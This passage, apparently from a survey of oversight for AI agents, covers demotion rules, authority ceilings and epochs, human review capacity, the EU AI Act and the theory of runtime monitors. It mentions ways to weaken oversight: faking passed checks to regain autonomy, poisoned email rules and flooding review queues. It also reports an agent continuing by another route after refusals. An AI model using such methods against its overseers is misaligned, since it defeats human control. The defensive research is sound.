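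Measuring new suppliers separately would expose the problem, but the company would need about 300 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At ten new suppliers a month, that would take two and a half years. The company may have to keep a reviewer for payments to new suppliers indefinitely, however good the agent's overall record is.

Weber and Taneja's pilot shows how an average can hide a weakness. When they moved requests to a new topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for whether an answer gave a clear and realistic next step was just 0.770. A language model assigned these scores, and each condition had only 40 to 60 prompts, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

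The research literature has a similar imbalance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or operate without a person in the loop. A good record in diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that an agent should be allowed to make the repair.

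Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, and they recommend planting known errors from time to time. Suppose reviewers correct 2% of the agent's payments but catch only 4 of 20 planted errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the agent's true error rate is about 10%.

### Fast reduction, slow restoration and false alarms

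Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes that agents lose autonomy quickly and regain it slowly. When a check on an agent's work fails, the assurance required for that class of action immediately rises one level. The agent may then need a person's confirmation for something it previously did alone. The requirement falls again only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for several evaluation cycles. Control engineers similarly use latching and hysteresis to stop control from switching back too soon.

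The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. No IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 25 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. It presents the rule as a reference design that developers do not have to follow.

The argument for this asymmetry is that missing a dangerous failure usually costs more than some unnecessary supervision. But the cost of supervision depends on how often the check is wrong. Suppose a check wrongly fails 2% of good payments, a single failure costs the agent its independence, and 50 consecutive passes restore it. An agent that never makes a mistake would keep its independence for 50 payments on average. The average number of payments it would then need to regain it is

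$$\frac{1 - 0.98^{50}}{0.02 \times 0.98^{50}} \approx 87$$

The agent would therefore spend nearly two-thirds of its time demoted despite doing nothing wrong. Zagarella recognises that a long waiting period makes recovery from a false failure too slow, and recommends adjusting the period to the severity of the possible consequences.

Weber and Taneja instead base demotion on a failure rate, so that ordinary variation in quality doesn't move an agent up and down. If demotion required more than five failures in a block of 50 payments, the same faulty check would wrongly demote the agent in only about one in 2,000 blocks. But the agent could also make five real mistakes in a block and keep its independence.

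Zagarella's draft gives two rules for reducing an agent's autonomy and does not fully reconcile them. In one passage, a single failed check is enough. In another, the reduction depends on the pass rate falling below a lower threshold. An agent that has passed 99 of its last 100 checks would lose autonomy under the first rule, but probably not under the second.

A company can respond differently to severe and minor failures. Shajari argues that one unusual observation doesn't prove that an agent has failed, since the agent may have had a good reason to change its plan. He would allow immediate intervention after a single severe and credible event, but require repetition or confirmation for minor ones. For example, the payment agent could lose its independence after trying to send money to the wrong account, but not after a formatting error. The gate would still block the individual payment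 in either case.

Attackers can exploit these rules to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. Zagarella warns that someone who inserts false passes into the log can speed up an agent's return to autonomy. Causing false failures could get the agent demoted and overload its reviewers.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused a model built for long-running tasks and later restored limited access with added monitoring. These proposals recommend a similar partial, conditional return.

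### A ceiling that performance cannot raise

If good results can always earn more authority, an agent that learns to produce good-looking results has no upper limit. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, therefore fix a ceiling $B$ when a person first grants authority. Whatever the system later proposes, the agent's active authority $P_t$ is only the part of the proposal that lies below the ceiling:

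$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Suppose the company sets a ceiling of 20,000 euros for payments without review and starts the agent at 10,000. The company can reduce the limit at any time without evidence. Good results may justify raising it to 15,000 and then to 20,000, but a proposal to raise it to 30,000 leaves it at 20,000. Raising the limit above 20,000 requires a new grant from someone authorized to give it.

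Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and error rates often come from the same session that would gain authority from a promotion. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to use all the authority allowed under the ceiling. The company should therefore set the ceiling according to the loss it could bear, even if it expects the agent to stay far below that level. A tighter security guarantee requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

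*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) has a ladder of five levels with slow promotion and automatic demotion. It defines an agent's effective authority as the overlap between the agent's level and the permissions that others have granted. If the bank accepts no more than 15,000 euros per payment, an agent promoted to a limit of 20,000 can still pay only 15,000 at a time.

Zhang and Zhang raise a separate question, whether the original grant still applies after the agent has changed. Suppose the payment agent reads an email with an instruction to always use the account on the latest invoice, and saves this as a permanent rule. Its tools and limits have not changed, and every payment it proposes is still under the ceiling. But the person who granted the authority evaluated the agent before it had that rule.

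For such cases, each grant has a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. Zhang and Zhang name six kinds of change that may matter:

- the model, instructions or memory;
- the available tools and credentials;
- delegation to other agents;
- the phase of the task, such as moving from testing code to deploying it;
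- outside content that becomes a lasting influence on the agent;
- the enforcement mechanism itself.

Deciding how sensitive the envelope should be is difficult. Suspending the grant whenever any byte changes would catch everything, but it would interrupt an agent that had only saved a harmless note. Watching only the list of tools would cause few interruptions but miss the rule from the email. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model but haven't measured how often needless interruptions or missed changes would occur.

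### Why authority is not a ladder

Dividing authority into levels implies that any two amounts of it can be ranked. Bilal and colleagues use levels that run from a read-only assistant to a system that continuously changes a network and checks the results. Each level has a set of tools and mandatory checks. Levels are easy to explain and administer. Shajari instead treats authority as having many dimensions, including permitted actions, monetary limits, degree of independence, the right to delegate and required approvals.

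Compare two sets of rules for payments without review:

- Rule set 1 allows up to 10,000 euros to any registered supplier.
- Rule set 2 allows up to 20,000 euros, but only to five long-standing suppliers.

Only rule set 1 allows a payment of 5,000 euros to a recent supplier, and only rule set 2 allows a payment of 15,000 euros to a long-standing one. Neither gives the agent more authority overall, so neither ranks above the other on a ladder of authority levels.

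Shajari's relation $A \preceq B$ holds only if $A$ is no more permissive than $B$ in any dimension. This makes authority a partial order, so some pairs can't be compared. For example, a limit of 5,000 euros for any registered supplier ranks below rule set 1, but neither of the two rule sets ranks below the other.

If a company replaces rule set 1 with rule set 2 after an incident, the agent can pay fewer suppliers but make larger payments, so the company might mistake the change for a restriction. Zhang and Zhang require evidence for a change that removes some permissions and adds others, just as they do for an expansion. To be sure it only reduces authority, the company can keep only what both rule sets allow, which is payments of up to 10,000 euros to the five long-standing suppliers.

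Even the ladder in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* combines two dimensions, authority and independence. An agent at its highest level has the most authority but needs the owner's approval for every action. Weber and Taneja avoid part of this problem by using separate tiers for each skill, so an agent can rise in one skill and fall in another.

### Authority epochs and the trading tests

A change in standing authority has to apply to actions that were authorized but have not yet executed, such as the queued trading order in Shajari's earlier example. To stop such an order from executing under its old authorization, Shajari uses an authority epoch, a number that increases by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes.

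1. The system authorizes the order while the epoch is 41, and the authorization carries that number.
2. New evidence leads the system to reduce the trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42.
3. The worker presents the order at the enforcement point next to the broker.
4. The enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and rejects the order.
5. If the agent still wants to trade, the system has to judge the order again under epoch 42.

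The epoch number increases whenever authority changes, whether it grows or shrinks. Raising the limit therefore also invalidates waiting orders, even those the new limit would allow, so they need a new decision. If the old limit later returns, the epoch becomes 43, and an order from epoch 41 remains invalid. This repeats some work but avoids having to determine which old authorizations are still harmless.

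Some changes affect one order without affecting the agent's authority. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to 10,000 dollars, and an order for 8,000 dollars also needs clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws the clearance, the agent's limit is still 10,000 dollars, so the epoch doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second number for the conditions behind individual authorizations, but his prototype doesn't implement it.

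In Shajari's trading tests, the local gateway compared epochs to reject outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. In tests other than the changes of market and colour theme, the program refused actions that nobody had explicitly permitted, and it could derive different authority from the same evidence when two owners had different policies.

The tests don't show how often a real trading agent would lose authority unnecessarily or keep it too long. The epoch is also only as current as the monitoring behind it. If the monitor reports a market crash ten minutes late, the epoch stays at 41 until then, and the order goes through.

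## Human review: capacity, approvals and legal duties

In the example above, the company's rules sent the invoice for 18,000 euros to a reviewer, who decided within 35 minutes. If the only qualified reviewer had been on holiday, the payment could have stayed "pending" for two weeks while everyone assumed somebody was dealing with it. The Runtime Assurance Contract therefore allows a task to enter the human-review state only if a qualified person can decide in time.

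### What a review needs before it starts

Zabolotnii's contract requires the company to specify in advance:

- who is accountable, here perhaps the head of accounts payable;
- which credentials a reviewer needs, such as authority to sign for up to 50,000 euros;
- the reviewer's right to veto the action;
- the deadline for an answer, for example the bank's cut-off time that afternoon;
- how long the queue may get and how much work one reviewer may have;
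- who owns the fallback, such as a treasurer who can agree a later payment date with the supplier.

Listing a reviewer on the rota does not satisfy the contract if that person already has too much to do. If the reviewer is overloaded or nobody answers in time, the payment waits or stops, and silence never counts as approval.

Existing software meets only part of this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run a language model as an agent. Four of them wait indefinitely for a person's answer. This prevents requests from being approved by timeout, but an unanswered request never reaches whoever is responsible for the fallback.

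Kaptein and colleagues warn against relying on approval alone. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can read carefully, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. A policy still has to determine when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

### Why a reviewer with spare time can still be late

Some actions need a faster review than a payment, which can often wait until the afternoon. Suppose an agent prepares medication orders in a hospital, and a clinician has to decide on each one within 15 minutes. If a review takes five minutes on average, the clinician can handle 12 an hour.

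The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that orders arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that the clinician takes the orders one at a time as they arrive. (Formally, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution.) Let $\lambda$ be the number of orders arriving per hour and $\mu$ the number the clinician can handle. If $\lambda < \mu$, the probability that an order takes longer than $t$ hours from arrival to decision is

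$$P(T > t) = e^{-(\mu - \lambda)t}$$

With 10 orders an hour and a 15-minute deadline, this gives $e^{-2 \times 0.25} = e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. With 6 an hour, it gives $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%. The average time from arrival to decision is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, which is 30 minutes in the busier case and 10 minutes in the quieter one.

At 10 orders an hour, the clinician is idle for an average of 10 minutes an hour, yet most orders miss the deadline because they arrive in clusters and the clinician cannot review them before they arrive. At 12 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing.

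### How many actions to mark for review

The hospital can turn the formula round. If it accepts that a share $\varepsilon$ of the orders will be late, the clinician can take at most

$$\lambda \leq \mu - \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{t}$$

orders an hour. For a clinician who can handle 12 an hour, the limits are:

| Share of late orders accepted | 15-minute deadline | One-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
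| 20% | 5.6 an hour | 10.4 an hour |
| 10% | 2.8 an hour | 9.7 an hour |
| 5% | almost none | 9.0 an hour |

The hospital cannot meet its target of at most 5% late reviews with a 15-minute deadline at any useful volume, because about 5% of reviews take longer than 15 minutes even when the clinician starts at once.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 orders an hour and the hospital accepts that 10% of decisions will be late. The hospital can then mark about 3 of the 100 orders for review by this clinician. If the risk analysis shows that 10 need review, the hospital needs more reviewers, a longer deadline or fewer orders from the agent. Relabelling the other 7 as harmless would shorten the queue without reducing the risk. A second clinician working from the same queue would cut the share of late decisions from 61% to about 8%.

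A queue limit follows from the same assumptions. An order that arrives when the clinician is free has a 5% chance of missing the deadline. The chance rises to 20% with one order ahead of it and 42% with two. A hospital that accepts a 20% risk for any one order should therefore admit an order only if at most one other is waiting or under review.

At 10 orders an hour, this rule turns away 27% of orders immediately, but 64% of all orders get a decision in time, compared with 39% without a limit. The owner of the fallback also learns of the problem at once instead of 15 minutes later. The gain disappears if the rejected orders rejoin the queue.

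Real delays can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time at 10 orders an hour would drop from 30 minutes to 17.5. But delays can grow when an incident on a ward produces a dozen orders at once or when clinicians take breaks, so the hospital should measure its own delays before relying on these numbers.

### What reviewers catch

If a clinician spent half as long on each order, the share of late orders would fall from 61% to 3%. A hospital that measured only punctuality would therefore reward rushed reviews.

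Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, or to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

The most detailed recent figures come from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, while an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which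 is stronger evidence that they approve commands carelessly, because it shows that they do object when they are reading.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, each tester saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

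These testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people protecting their own systems may well be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a reviewer who sees five invoices a day may do much better than one who sees five hundred, though the experiment did not test invoices.

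Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with approval switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched it off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the requests gave users too little information to judge.

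A long run of approvals, like a low correction rate, may be weak evidence that an agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

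People may also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This may be a good use of attention when a developer can restore the code, but it would not help with a bank transfer, which is complete before anyone can interrupt it.

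### Better requests, and fewer of them

A reviewer can only judge what the request shows. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving it lets any code in the file run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that the request show the harness's own warning before the agent's description, because the model may write a calm explanation for a dangerous command. It also suggests that a notification on a locked phone should let the user refuse a request but not approve it.

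For the invoice, the reviewer should see the account number, the amount, the age of the bank confirmation and anything that has changed since the last payment to this supplier. The gate can take all of these from its own records. The agent's summary, "routine invoice from a known supplier", should appear below these details.

Sending users fewer approval requests also helps, depending on which requests are removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage, cut requests by 84%. "Always allow" buttons also reduce requests, but they extend the agent's permissions without anyone noticing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each request makes the user more likely to approve the next. In the simulation, reducing requests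 improved security only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The paper assumed a rate for this fatigue, and changing the rate changed which policy performed best.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Software can also sort cases before they reach a person. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system modelled on the hierarchy of nurse, physician and specialist:

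1. One language model chooses the kinds of expertise a medical case needs, and another assigns the chosen expert agents to three tiers.
2. Each agent in the lowest tier rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasons, and says whether to escalate the case.
3. If any agent or the tier as a whole wants to escalate, the case moves up. The next tier can send it back with comments.
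4. A final model combines all the opinions into an assessment. The system can also ask a clinician for help.

Kim and colleagues report that their system had the best results on four of five safety benchmarks. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. The test has 62 scenarios and scores whether an answer fits a specified ethical principle, such as fairness, rather than whether a patient gets the right treatment. On another benchmark, the paper describes lower scores as safer but marks the highest score as the best, so the result is hard to interpret. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

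The agents often requested human review while reporting confidence above 90%, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. If the system had escalated only uncertain cases, many of these cases would not have reached a clinician. This gives Kim and colleagues some support for routing cases by possible harm as well as by the agent's uncertainty.

In the hospital example, if lower tiers settled 4 of the 10 orders arriving each hour, 6 would be left for the clinician and late decisions would fall from 61% to 22%. But Zabolotnii's contract denies learned components the authority to approve orders, so the models could not settle them that way. They could still send back incomplete orders and move urgent ones to the front, but this would save less of the clinician's time. The escalation rule that Kim and colleagues tested does not account for whether a clinician is free, so the hospital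 would have to add that check.

### When refusing does the harm

Rejecting an action because nobody is available to review it may harm the people it was meant to help. Zabolotnii mentions delayed care, denied service and unequal access to scarce reviewers. If a hospital has a qualified clinician only during the day, patients admitted at night face most of the delays. He has not measured these harms in deployment or tried to estimate them in his tests.

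The objection can be extended to defend approval by timeout. Suppose one medication order in 200 contains a harmful error, and missing a dose does a tenth as much harm as such an error. Releasing 200 orders without review would then cause one unit of harm. Withholding them all would cause 20, so in this example a strict rule against automatic approval does 20 times as much harm as it prevents.

If the numbers are right, though, they support exempting those orders from review altogether. The person accountable for the policy can examine the evidence and decide in advance to exempt, for example, repeat doses of a familiar drug. Approval by timeout would release dangerous orders as well as familiar ones, mostly when the reviewer is overloaded. Someone could also get a bad order approved by flooding the queue and waiting for the timeout.

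The calculation also assumes that a withheld order leaves the patient with nothing, which isn't the case if there is a working fallback. An on-call doctor could write the order by hand, or a nurse could continue the last confirmed prescription where that is safe. Zabolotnii asks for limits on service delays and a named owner of the fallback for this reason, but both take resources. If a hospital has cut its night staff because the agent usually works well enough, a withheld order may now do more harm than it would have done before the hospital had an agent. A hospital that can fund neither reviewers nor a fallback has a good reason not to use the agent for this task.

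### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The classification follows lists in the law, so it does not always match Zabolotnii's use of the term. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act, but one that pays ordinary invoices normally would not. The medication agent could count as high-risk as part of a regulated medical device.

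Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the current dates of application:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The original general date was 2 August 2026. Papers that still give it, including the March 2026 paper by Kaptein and colleagues, predate the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text.

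It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26. However, for some systems built into products, the Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include logging and oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so a manufacturer of medical devices cannot yet be sure which of the Act's requirements will apply to it.

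The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both.

**Article 12** requires the provider to design the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that they must be able to ensure the system is used as intended. They must also be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Because the duty concerns design, a provider cannot meet it with a written instruction to check the output.

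**Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. Employers must also inform affected workers. "Necessary support" can reasonably include enough time to decide, but the article is less specific on this point than Zabolotnii's contract and sets no deadline or maximum queue.

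**Article 72** requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data about a system's performance after they have sold it or put it into service.

### Which duties a gate helps to meet

A company with a working gate and a full evidence record would already have some of what these articles require:

| Article | What the gating scheme contributes | What the provider or deployer still has to do |
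|---|---|---|
| 12 (logs) | A record of every transition and gate result | Record relevant events that never reach the gate |
| 14 (oversight) | A hold before the action, a veto and a way to stop | Design a system that people can understand and challenge |
| 26 (deployers) | Checks on the reviewer's role, credentials and workload | Train reviewers, inform workers, report incidents |
| 72 (monitoring) | Data on refusals, overrides and late reviews | Find harm that passed every gate, and correct its causes |

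Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves each rejection. The gate can ensure that no rejection goes out without the recruiter's decision, and the record can prove it. Neither shows whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants. Finding that out requires examining the training data and the results, work that other articles of the Act cover. The technical documentation and the conformity assessment also have to be completed separately.

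In its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define the points at which a person must approve an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and advise against any high-risk use of agents. The Spanish supervisory agency AESIA has issued a guideline on Article 14, but it covers high-risk AI systems in general. The amended Act also requires the Commission to request technical standards from the European standards organisations without undue delay. Once the EU has adopted these standards, providers who follow them can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

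Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Under a checklist, a company would pass by showing that it has appointed a trained reviewer with the power to say no, but the coding testers who let through 86% of the dangerous commands also had that power. An experiment would put faulty cases into the queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

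## What a gate can and cannot guarantee

Planting faulty cases in a queue measures how often reviewers miss them. For a gate that applies fixed rules, a proof can sometimes show that the gate will never let a certain kind of action through, whatever the agent proposes. Whether such a proof exists depends on the rule. The company in the payment example can have one for its daily limit of 100,000 euros, but not for a rule that a confirmation to the supplier must eventually follow every payment, even though that rule looks just as simple.

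### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of actions that an agent carries out, and in principle it may continue forever. Let $P$ be the set of runs that a policy permits. The policy is a safety property if every forbidden run reaches a finite point after which nothing can repair the violation:

$$\sigma \notin P \implies \text{some finite beginning } \sigma' \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation in } P$$

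The daily limit is a safety property because once the agent has paid out 100,001 euros in a day, no later action can make that day compliant.

A policy is a liveness property if the agent can still comply after any finite sequence of actions:

$$\text{every finite run } \sigma' \text{ has a continuation in } P$$

The confirmation rule is a liveness property. An agent that has made a thousand payments without confirming any of them can still send all the confirmations later, so at no point has it definitively broken the rule.

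These definitions follow Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), which notes that every other property combines a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay every approved invoice, but never more than 100,000 euros a day" is one example. The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A requirement that a hospital eventually order more oxygen is a liveness property, even though it matters greatly for patients' safety.

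### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. He proved that they are all safety properties. The argument goes as follows:

1. The monitor has access to one run only, so the policy must classify each run by itself.
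2. The monitor does not know what the program will do next. If it allowed a forbidden beginning in the hope that later steps would repair it, the program might end before those steps came. The policy must therefore forbid every continuation of a forbidden beginning.
3. To stop a forbidden run, the monitor has to reject it after a finite number of steps.

Together, these conditions give the definition of a safety property.

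The first condition excludes some important policies. For example, an employer may require that an applicant's age not affect how an agent ranks them. Checking this means comparing the actual run with one in which the same applicant was younger, but a monitor observes only the actual run.

Schneider describes the remaining policies with security automata, which read a program's steps one at a time and stop the program if no transition allows the next one. His automaton for "send no message after reading a file" has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton to "file read", which has no transition for sending. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their policies, so a company can add rules without redesigning the old ones. The Simplex pattern's invariance guarantee is also a safety property.

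The converse of Schneider's result is false, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), explain why by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until the clock has ticked often enough.
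- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. This is a safety property, since a missed deadline stays missed. But when the deadline arrives, the monitor can neither stop the clock nor make the delivery.

Halting the program would not help with the delivery, because time still passes. The hospital's gate can refuse a doubtful oxygen order, but for the same reason it cannot guarantee that an order goes out by Friday.

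### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues describe more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can therefore hold back actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them all once the whole sequence is acceptable.

This lets it enforce every safety property whose acceptable histories a program can recognise, except the useless policy that forbids everything. It can also enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues call this larger class renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable. Database transactions work this way, since the data may be inconsistent during a transaction but not at the end.

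For the payment agent, an edit automaton could hold each payment until the agent has prepared the confirmation, then release both. Similarly, the staging systems described earlier queue an agent's outside actions until the whole task has passed its checks.

Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to perform an action and decide later whether to allow it if the action needs an outside system. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Payments have the same problem if the confirmation must include the bank's transaction number, which exists only after the money has moved.

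Overlapping payments cause another difficulty. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always makes the next payment before confirming the last. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment, at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton can never release the sequence in its original order. Limited memory restricts edit automata further. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, a 2021 paper on industrial control computers, notes that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that ordinary finite automata can describe.

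### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

Edit automata get their extra power from delay, and an agent's gate loses that power as soon as it releases a payment. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a paper from July of that year, determines what such a gate can still enforce. The theorem has these premises:

- The gate decides on each action before it takes effect, and nobody can reverse an action it has allowed.
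- It bases its decision on the actions already carried out, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a supplier is registered. These answers are always correct.
- A blocked action has no effect at all.
- The gate's program has a finite number of internal states, a few stored values, and counters, for example one for each supplier.

Ray counts a policy as enforced only if the gate is both sound and transparent. A sound gate prevents every violation, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate never blocks or changes an action in a run that complies with the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a gate that blocked every action would count as enforcing any safety property.

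By Ray's theorem, a gate of this kind can enforce a policy with at least one permitted run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise which histories are still acceptable.

One direction describes how to build the gate. The gate runs the program that recognises acceptable histories and blocks a proposal exactly when adding it would make the history unacceptable. The history therefore stays acceptable after every step, and because any violation of a safety property shows at a finite point, the run never violates the policy. The gate is also transparent, meaning that it never blocks a step of a compliant run, because every beginning of such a run is acceptable.

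For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some permitted run. Let the agent propose these actions in order:

1. When the agent proposes $x_1$, the gate has no way to tell the forbidden run from a permitted one that starts with the same action. Transparency requires it to allow $x_1$.
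2. The same holds for $x_2$, because some permitted run begins with $x_1, x_2$, and for every later action.
3. The gate therefore lets the whole forbidden run through, so it is not sound.

This contradiction proves that the policy is a safety property. The gate's program can then recognise acceptable histories, because they are exactly the ones it lets through unchanged.

Ray's paper has a gap here because its formal definition of soundness counts only violations that appear after finitely many steps. The confirmation rule has no such violations, so a gate that allowed everything would enforce it under that definition, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite run to obey the policy. This correction does not affect how gates are constructed for safety properties.

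Ray also proves that a gate cannot get around the limit by blocking at random or by replacing the proposed action with another. Substitution can still make a gate more useful if it replaces a refused action with an acceptable one instead of stopping the agent.

### The daily limit and the confirmation

The theorem and the work on clocks sort possible rules for the payment agent as follows:

| Rule | Can the gate enforce it? | Reason |
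|---|---|---|
| Pay out at most 100,000 euros a day | Yes | It can refuse the payment that would exceed the limit |
| Pay only if someone has confirmed the account within 24 hours | Yes | It cannot stop a confirmation from expiring, but it can refuse the payment |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No | No finite history is a final violation |
| A confirmation follows every payment within an hour | No | It can neither stop the clock nor make the agent write |
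| No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed | Yes | It can refuse the new payment |

To enforce the daily limit, the gate needs one counter and a trustworthy clock. If the agent has already paid out 91,000 euros that day, the gate allows a payment of 9,000 euros and refuses one of 9,001. The counter resets to zero each day.

Under the confirmation rule, the gate has to allow or refuse the first payment immediately. It must allow the payment, because the agent may send the confirmation afterwards. If the agent then only looks up invoices and never sends the confirmation, it breaks the rule without taking any action that the gate could have refused.

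The last rule in the table is the closest enforceable substitute. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can still stop without providing it, just as the payment agent can stop before confirming a payment, but the rule limits the problem to a single payment. If the company needs every confirmation to go out, it should have ordinary software send them automatically after each payment, and monitor that software for failures.

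### Checking the rules in advance

Before deployment, a company may want to run a basic check on whether its rules can ever block anything, since a typing error might make a condition impossible to meet. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every possible set of rules.

The difficulty arises when a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, because someone can then write rules that imitate any computer program. A tool that could always determine whether the rules would ever block an action could also determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. The gate can still apply such rules one action at a time, because that only requires following the next step.

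The question becomes answerable if counters only go up, the rules compare each counter with fixed numbers, and the rules for one supplier do not depend on the counters for another. If the highest limit in the rules is 100,000 euros, a checking tool can treat all totals above it as one case. It can also examine one representative supplier instead of thousands. The memory the tool needs then grows manageably with the size of the rule set, although the check may take a very long time.

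Spending limits, quotas and a ban on messages after someone revokes access fit within these restrictions. A budget that refunds can replenish does not, because its counter can go down as well as up. A tool may still be able to check a particular set of rules like that, but Ray's method no longer guarantees an answer.

Basin and colleagues found a similar limit on deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given policy. A program can decide this for policies that a finite automaton can describe, but no program can decide it for all context-free policies, a larger class that includes rules about nested pairs of actions.

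### When the gate depends on a fallible judge

So far we have assumed that the gate's checks are always correct. That is realistic for adding up payments, but not for deciding whether an invoice matches a contract. If the gate relies on a language model for that decision, it will miss some violations and block some good actions.

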